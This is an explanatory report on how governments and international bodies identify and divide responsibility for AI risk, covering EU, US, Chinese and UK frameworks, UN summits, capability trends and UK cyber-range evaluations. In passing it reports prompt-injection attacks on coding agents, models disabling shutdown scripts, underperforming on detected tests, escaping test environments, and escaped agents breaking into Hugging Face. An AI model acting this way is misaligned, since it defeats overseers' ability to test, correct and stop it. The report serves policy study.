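# Managing AI risk across countries: how governments and international bodies identify risks from AI and divide responsibility for them

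## What managing AI risk involves and who takes part

Managing AI risk means finding out what harm artificial intelligence could do, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and keeping it within that limit. Companies do this for the models they build and governments do it for the people they answer to, while international bodies try to coordinate governments' efforts. The harms range from fraud and fake sexual images, which are already common, to infrastructure attacks and AI systems that people can no longer reliably stop. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, which affect nearly every country.

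### Risk and the cycle of managing it

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose that each year one kind of failure has a one-in-ten chance of injuring 100 people, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring a million. Both come to ten expected injuries a year, but few governments would treat them alike. A country can absorb the first and learn from it. The second might overwhelm its hospitals, and nobody can check its estimated probability against past cases because there are none. Much of the argument about advanced AI concerns harms like the second.

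Risk management is a repeating cycle of identifying what could go wrong, assessing how likely and how bad it is, deciding what level of risk to accept, acting, and checking whether the action worked. Aircraft certification is a familiar example. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new design, and the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft, and the agency begins an initial risk assessment. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet, including special conditions where needed. Next, the manufacturer drafts a plan for each rule, stating which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance. The FAA audits the factory, inspects prototypes and oversees test flights. If all goes well, it issues a type certificate,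 which approves the design, and then a production certificate, which allows mass production.

In practice the steps overlap. Most decisions come before most of the testing, because the rules set in advance how safe an aircraft must be and the tests only establish whether it meets that standard. Checking also has to continue after approval. The FAA spent about five years certifying Boeing's 737 MAX, finishing in March 2017. Its experts tested the flight-control system in the air, including the software known as MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and MCAS played a part in both.

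### Assessing a risk and acting on it

Engineers can use tests to settle whether a wing will hold at a given load. But people who agree on the chance of failure can still disagree about whether it is low enough to let the aircraft carry passengers, because that depends on how they weigh lives against fares and jobs. Somebody must have the legal power to ground the aircraft and must answer for the decision.

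One body can both make a finding and act on it. Under the US statute, in OpenJurist's copy, the head of the FAA must issue a type certificate on finding that an aircraft is properly designed and meets the minimum standards. After an aviation accident, two bodies divide these jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, says it investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The FAA must reply formally, stating what it will or will not do and why, but it need not adopt the recommendations.

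A body that has approved a design has a reason to judge it favorably later, while a body that only advises may have no effect even when its advice is right.

Regulators also rely on the companies they regulate. US law lets the FAA delegate some certification work to manufacturers' staff, who may in some cases issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA says it has never let companies certify themselves. But in September 2022 it required these companies to report and investigate every allegation of employer interference with staff doing FAA work, which suggests that such pressure does occur.

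Governments rely on companies much more heavily in AI than in aviation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also write most of the rules, set their own thresholds for holding a model back, and decide whether a model is safe to release.

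Better evidence would help governments manage AI risk, but they would still have to decide when they had enough of it to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel has a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it, so both leave the choice to governments.

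### The models and how people measure them

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. The model behind a chatbot may also write software, summarise medical notes and answer a shop's customers, whereas a narrow system might only screen eye scans for diabetic damage. The risks of a general-purpose model are hard to list in advance because its developer cannot foresee every use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Newer models soon overtake them, but the older models keep the same capabilities.

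An AI agent plans and takes actions by itself, for example by running software or using a web browser. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may send a payment or delete files before anybody looks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that such systems can cause harm with no identifiable human in the loop.

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A computer's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at 200,000 chips and a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A hundred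 days at that peak would total about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though real training runs fall well short of the peak. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that growth has driven much of the improvement in what models can do. Regulators find compute an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, tests ability. According to the panel's figures, the best models now answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. Other evaluations test safeguards by trying to get past them. Attackers who hid instructions in documentation and code repositories got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A low score on a test of dangerous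 abilities is weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

### Why the matter crosses borders

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and those elsewhere 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

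The computing figures are less certain than they look. The same 75% and 15% appear in Pilz and colleagues, whose data stop in March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. They also point out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. Newer estimates measure other things. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production data and puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap in ownership is wider. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. China is much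 closer to the United States in AI models than in computing power, so computing power is an imperfect guide to what each country can build.

The Netherlands and Taiwan also matter because of their role in making chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the leading chips. The panel notes that each company has at least 80% of its world market.

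AI models are easy to distribute across borders. A developer that sells access over the internet and keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut customers off, including a foreign hospital or ministry that depends on the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and copy the model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the model after that, and the panel rates the developer's power to prevent misuse at that point as almost none. Open weights still appeal to countries without their own developers, because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign company can switch the model off.

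The comparison with aircraft fails here because a country can turn away an aircraft it has not approved, but a downloaded file doesn't go through a similar check. Suppose one government makes its companies test a model for six months before release, and in the meantime a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The first country then faces the same misuse despite the delay. Its companies will complain that they lost customers for no benefit, and other governments will notice. The value of the delay depends on how far behind the less careful developer is. If it is two years behind, six months of testing does little harm and gives defenders time to fix what the tests uncover.

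Controls on hardware are also evaded. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. The wide range suggests how hard it is for one state to check how much computing power another has.

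Concentration has one advantage for managing the risk, because an agreement between two governments and a few companies would, for now, cover almost all frontier development.

### The main actors

The participants differ in what they can find out and in what they can order.

| Actor | Part in assessing risk | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US, Alibaba and Moonshot in China | Design and run most tests of their own models | Decide whether to train, release or restrict a model |
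| European Union | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, monitors general-purpose models | The Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on companies that supply such models in the EU |
| United States | A centre in the Commerce Department tests models by agreement with developers | The White House relies largely on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord of September 2026 |
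| China | State-backed institutes test models and help to draft standards | The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the public |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their risks | The institute advises and cannot regulate |
| United Nations | The scientific panel summarises the evidence | The Global Dialogue brings governments together but cannot bind them |
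| Most other states | Lack the expertise to assess frontier models | Can regulate how people and firms use AI at home |

US documents now use "super intelligence" for all AI, the administration's official name for it since September 2026.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Governments have discussed these risks at a series of summits, each with a different host, and since 2026 at the UN as well.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, among them misuse, problems of control and cyberattacks. The meeting also led to the *International AI Safety Report*.
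- May 2024, Seoul: sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models.
- February 2025, Paris: the agenda widened to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series, with access to AI and its benefits high on the agenda.
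- 6–7 July 2026, Geneva: the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The summits' titles changed along with the agenda. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

The UN General Assembly gave every government an equal seat at the Dialogue in Geneva, whereas a summit's host chooses whom to invite. Representatives of 170 countries came, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). They had the UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, less than a year after the United Nations set up the panel on 26 August 2025. The written submissions revealed a division that the summits had partly hidden. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (developing the skills, computing power and institutions to use and oversee AI) first, while most other groups put safety first,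 according to *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026).

The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments in Geneva not to wait for it. According to Donmez, she urged them to start protecting children from AI harms immediately rather than wait for a framework that all 193 member states could accept.

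## Deciding which risks count

Governments that regulate or test AI usually publish a list of the harms they expect from it, and these lists overlap a good deal. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The framing matters because once officials list a harm, some agency normally has to hire specialists and test for it, while there may be no agency responsible for a harm they leave off.

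### Europe and the United States

The EU has one list for uses of AI and another for the most capable models. Lawmakers sorted the uses by the danger they pose to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The AI Act bans a few of them, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, and it requires labels on chatbots and deepfakes. Most other uses carry no special duties, so a company can freely use a model to draft adverts, but using the same model to shortlist job candidates counts as high-risk. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is similar. It lists ten "high-impact" fields, such as energy, hiring and lending, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary on how countries define AI risk.

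The EU's list of risks from AI models applies however the models are used. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", with effects that can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives these examples: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

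US federal documents are mostly about adversaries and rivals. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risk. Before the White House released a further policy framework in March 2026, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated regulation itself as one of the risks, warning that differing state laws could "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (quoted in Yao and Lin, 2026, *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

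These two American worries conflict. Holding back a model that can break into computer systems gives defenders time to prepare but gives Chinese developers time to catch up. The administration has mostly favored speed. Mint reported that Trump asked US companies in 2026 not to slow down and has consistently dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

### China's framework

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has issued the country's fullest statement on AI risk every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies have no legal duty to follow it. However, the law professor Wen Yuheng explains in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products.

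Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covered nearly thirty risks. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), its concerns included political control of content, falling demand for "traditional labor", terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, and flaws that pass from open models into the products built on them. The drafters wanted people to "retain the final decision-making authority" and proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations.

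TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks are weaknesses in the technology itself, such as false outputs, bias and stolen weights. Application risks arise when AI is used, with separate entries for AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks. Derivative risks are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

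The passages on human control have become much more concrete. In 2024 the drafters wrote only that they could not rule out a future AI that copied itself and sought power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2026 text describes reported incidents in which models rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. TC260 lists this behaviour with false outputs among model defects, as a problem engineers should already be addressing.

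Countries that use the phrase "loss of control" may mean different things by it. In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), researchers at Tsinghua University found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. They distinguish a system failing to run as its rules or users require from people losing the ability to steer it at all. In a May 2026 policy, China named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and asked developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. That seems closer to the first, milder meaning. American and Chinese negotiators could agree on a sentence about loss of control while one side meant an agent that deletes the wrong files and the other meant an AI that nobody can switch off.

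The US and China openly disagree about export controls. The US government restricts chip sales to China as a protective measure, while China's TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI.

A long list of risks also shows little about priorities. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that control over politically sensitive content had been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs had been secondary. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has published a list of six risks that puts political security first, followed by cyberattacks, leaked secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. His list does not include AI escaping human control. But the regulators have begun drafting a mandatory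 national standard for the safety of AI agents, Outlook India reports, which would give legal force to a part of the framework that has little to do with censorship.

### Security, rights and access

Britain changed the emphasis of its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, by renaming it the AI Security Institute. When the institute opened in November 2023, it planned to evaluate effects on society, among other things. In the 2025 announcement, the government cited "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start, so the new name partly reflected existing work. "Security" here includes present harms such as fraud and child abuse,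 but the government dropped unfairness that involves no attacker.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. It requires that activities throughout an AI system's life be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Under this standard, the danger may well be the state itself, for instance when police scan faces at a protest or a welfare office cuts off benefits by algorithm. The treaty leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security, so it doesn't cover much of what Washington and London put first.

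Governments without leading AI developers often worry more about being left out. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly resolved, without a vote, to bridge "digital divides between and within countries", and governments meeting in Geneva in 2026 put capacity-building ahead of safety. Exclusion would leave a country's schools and clinics without useful systems. These governments also fear depending on a foreign company that can raise the price or withdraw access, or be ordered to by its home government. A cheap subscription to an American or Chinese model reduces exclusion but deepens dependence, so the two fears need different answers. Poor preparation also makes the other risks worse. Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, told a seminar in July 2026 that high-income countries were much better prepared for AI risks (Global Times, *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity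 of fairer, inclusive AI*).

### What changes with the list

The way a government frames AI risk most clearly affects which agency takes charge. NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, had long handled federal AI benchmarks and standards. Once the June 2026 order defined the models of concern by their hacking ability, the director of the National Security Agency was given the job of deciding which models qualify, in consultation with NIST, according to the National Law Review. Intelligence officials know more than standards officials about how hostile states attack networks, but they also classify their benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

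In China, the way officials classify AI risk affects who advises on it. They treat it as an extension of cybersecurity, so a cybersecurity committee drafts the framework. According to OhmyNews, the participants the committee organised for version 3.0 included 26 research institutes, universities and companies. The framework therefore covers poisoned data, software components and the permissions given to agents in detail. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, and Alibaba publishes open-weight models. Version 2.0 proposed only that assessment of the danger that flaws in such models spread "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. There is no evidence that the companies softened the passage, though they had a reason to.

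The risks a government lists also shape what gets tested. The EU counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so developers who follow its code of practice have to examine whether a model could deceptively change what large numbers of people believe or do. American officials' tests of hacking ability don't measure this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) says the chapter covers models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The EU's tests are therefore unlikely to catch a recruitment tool that turns down too many women, even if it runs on one of those models.

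Bias is the obvious example of a harm left out in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has instructions to concentrate on other risks. Discrimination remains illegal, and the equality and data protection regulators can still act on it, but neither has the institute's access to unreleased frontier models. They are therefore less well placed than the institute to notice before release if a new model treats people differently by accent or surname.

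### One model under four framings

Suppose a developer builds a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Attackers could use the model to break into systems, and defenders could use it to repair them.

The EU treats the danger that an open-weight model will help attackers exploit software flaws as a systemic risk, under the heading of cyber offence, and makes the AI Office responsible for it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. But its orders bind the developer, who cannot recall copies of the model. In practice, much of the work would pass to the companies whose software has the flaws and to the organisations that run the model. According to Help Net Security's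 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that organisations running such models may have to supply security controls that a provider would otherwise handle.

In Washington, the release is a national security risk, and the National Security Agency would be the first to assess it. If the developer is American, officials can ask for early access and urge delay, but they cannot use the June order to forbid the release because it rules out compulsory licensing. Prosecutors could charge people who use the model to break into computers. Other officials might welcome the release because, as *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out, the US government sees strategic value in advanced open models. If the developer is Chinese, the release is also a sign that the American lead is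 shrinking.

In Beijing the model fits at least two entries in TC260's framework: the spread of cyberattack ability to people without technical skill, and the risk that users strip the safeguards from an open model when nobody can repair every copy. The Cyberspace Administration would take the lead, and both developers and users would have duties. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网, describes version 3.0 as setting red lines for people who download and use open models. Chinese leaders also want open models to exist. The Chinese lab Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The state security minister has been more alarmed by closed American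 models, which he thinks could endanger China's critical infrastructure, so from his position a flaw-finding model that Chinese engineers can inspect and run themselves is partly a defence.

An official in a country with no leading developer would have reasons both to fear the release and to want it. Attackers would use the model against hospital and tax systems that nobody has updated for years. Yet without open weights, only foreign companies and their chosen partners might have a tool for finding the weaknesses in those systems. An open-weight model helped Hugging Face, which hosts such models, after escaped OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, The Straits Times reports. Responding to the weaknesses would fall to the national computer emergency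 team, where there is one, and the team would probably face many urgent repairs at once.

Under each of these framings, the developer decides whether to publish. Özcan and colleagues observe that developers make this decision solely on their own judgment, without a shared standard. EU law requires the developers of the most capable models to assess the risk, but they do so themselves. China perhaps has the most room to intervene. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while regulators finished their rules.

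### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Researchers and campaigners disagree about which harms should come first. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that had called for a pause in AI development. They objected that it focused on imagined future systems instead of the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. There are strong arguments for their position. Present harms have victims who can testify, and regulators can measure these harms, try a remedy and see whether it works. There is also little reason to trust a government with harder problems if it cannot protect teenagers from fake sexual images.

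Some on this side suspect that people who warn of catastrophe benefit from doing so. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that fear and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Chinese state media had gone further that month. After the heads of three American companies asked for slower development, China Daily called the request a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, CNA reported. The same suspicion could also apply to these critics, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and China's industry has promoted them, and a motive for exaggerating a danger does not show that the danger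 is small.

People who put catastrophic risks first reply that laws and officials already deal with present harms. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, but hardly any law covers an AI system that resists being shut down. They add that no country can learn by trial and error from a harm that kills a large part of its population. At the same UN meeting, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, named the threats that need international cooperation: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power, which Gebru also lists.

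Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In a world of about eight billion people, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, or 80 million a year, which is more than now die each year from all causes combined. At that figure, it is hard to justify putting any other risk first. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths a year, less than 1% of the number killed on the world's roads. Critics often offer no lower estimate because they doubt that anyone can make a useful one without past cases.

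A common reply, with considerable merit, is that the two camps need not choose, because both can use the same institutions. Bengio and Delangue named different dangers at the UN, but both asked for common international arrangements for reporting or disclosing AI incidents. Staff who know how to get past a model's refusals can test both whether it will produce a fake nude and whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen. The EU is trying this approach and plans to track sexually explicit material, faked photos and cyber threats to public infrastructure under one law, Fortune (2026) reported.

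The reply fails when the remedy for one harm makes another worse, and open weights are the clearest example. Delangue wants capable models to be widely available so that power is not concentrated in a few hands, while anyone worried mainly about engineered pathogens wants access to the most capable models to be tightly restricted and monitored. Making one agency responsible for both risks does not make it easier to decide whether to discourage a release.

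Work on discrimination and work on security can share staff more easily than evidence. Someone turned down for a job by a biased system needs findings that she can read and use in court, while results on weapons and hacking are often too dangerous to publish. An agency used to keeping secrets may withhold both. The tests also differ, because a laboratory can examine a model's knowledge of toxins before release, but discrimination often appears only when a particular employer uses a particular product. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that companies' safety frameworks leave out, in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. A shared institution that builds on those frameworks is likely to leave out the same dangers.

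A shared institution must also decide what to do first, as the EU's timetable shows. The AI Office gained its powers over the most capable models in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security. But they set an earlier date, 2 December 2026, for a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. They may have acted faster on this harm because its victims are obvious and the prohibition is simple. Discrimination in hiring is just as current a problem, but the people it harms often never learn why they were turned down.

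## Estimating how risk grows with capability

After deciding which harms to worry about, a government needs some idea of how fast they are growing. Most official warnings about advanced AI rely on an argument that goes from what models can do to how much harm they could cause:

1. AI models can complete longer and harder tasks every year.
2. Some of those tasks are dangerous.
3. As models become cheaper and easier to get, more people can have the dangerous tasks done.
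4. Safeguards and defences improve more slowly than the models do.

If all this is true, the risk grows as models become more capable. There is very strong evidence that models are improving, but weaker evidence that defences are falling behind. Even a government that accepts the whole argument cannot use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

### Longer and harder tasks

The UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The range matches two estimates based on work by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. METR (2026) estimates that the doubling time was around seven months from 2019 to 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates from METR's results that the doubling time since late 2024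 has been 4.2 months. The panel's range therefore seems to combine a long-run average with a faster recent pace, and the lower figure is probably the better estimate of the current pace.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, regardless of how long the AI takes. It pays programmers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and has each model try every task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed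 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the tasks involve software and have answers a computer can check. Few are long. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, used much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where judgement mattered. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

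Statisticians have also questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents an equal gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated doubling time is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while errors in those timings could more than double or halve the horizons.

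AI models do less well on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark projections with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI use by their own staff. At OpenAI, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was nine minutes. The benchmark projections were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

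This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do a researcher's whole job, but it is less reassuring about misuse. An employer needs work done properly nearly every time, while a criminal who can easily try a thousand targets may be satisfied with one success in fifty. Models also do best on tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer.

The pace could increase further because AI now helps to build AI. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs may explain much of the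 acceleration, according to Naam. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Dangerous tasks

Most software work is harmless, so AISI measures hacking separately. It estimates how long each hacking task takes an expert, then finds the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. Over two years, the revision raises the projected increase from eightfold to about 34-fold.

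AISI then ran short of hard tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

A real intrusion also requires many steps in the right order, so AISI builds simulated company networks and asks models to take control of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026, on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

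| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial control systems) | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
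| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately include a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The networks differ too much to calculate a rate of progress from April to December, but capability clearly increased.

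The test also made things easier for the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The lack of staff is probably the most serious limitation, since an alert security team would have 15 hours to notice a model that needs that long to break in. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that "AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Many real networks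 may be less secure than the simulated one.

The public evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. By December 2025, models were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work they could not have done before, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Neither finding involves making a weapon, and no government can safely test whether a model would help someone make one. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice, and a knowledge test does not measure how far a model can make up for a lack of these.

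### Who gains the ability

Skilled criminals and intelligence services could break into company networks long before AI could. Cheaper and more widely available models may let many others do the same.

Open-weight models are the main route to wider access, because people can use them without anyone's permission. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models to reach hacking abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027, assuming the gap stays about the same. AISI cautions that its comparison cannot be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps in closed models' performance.

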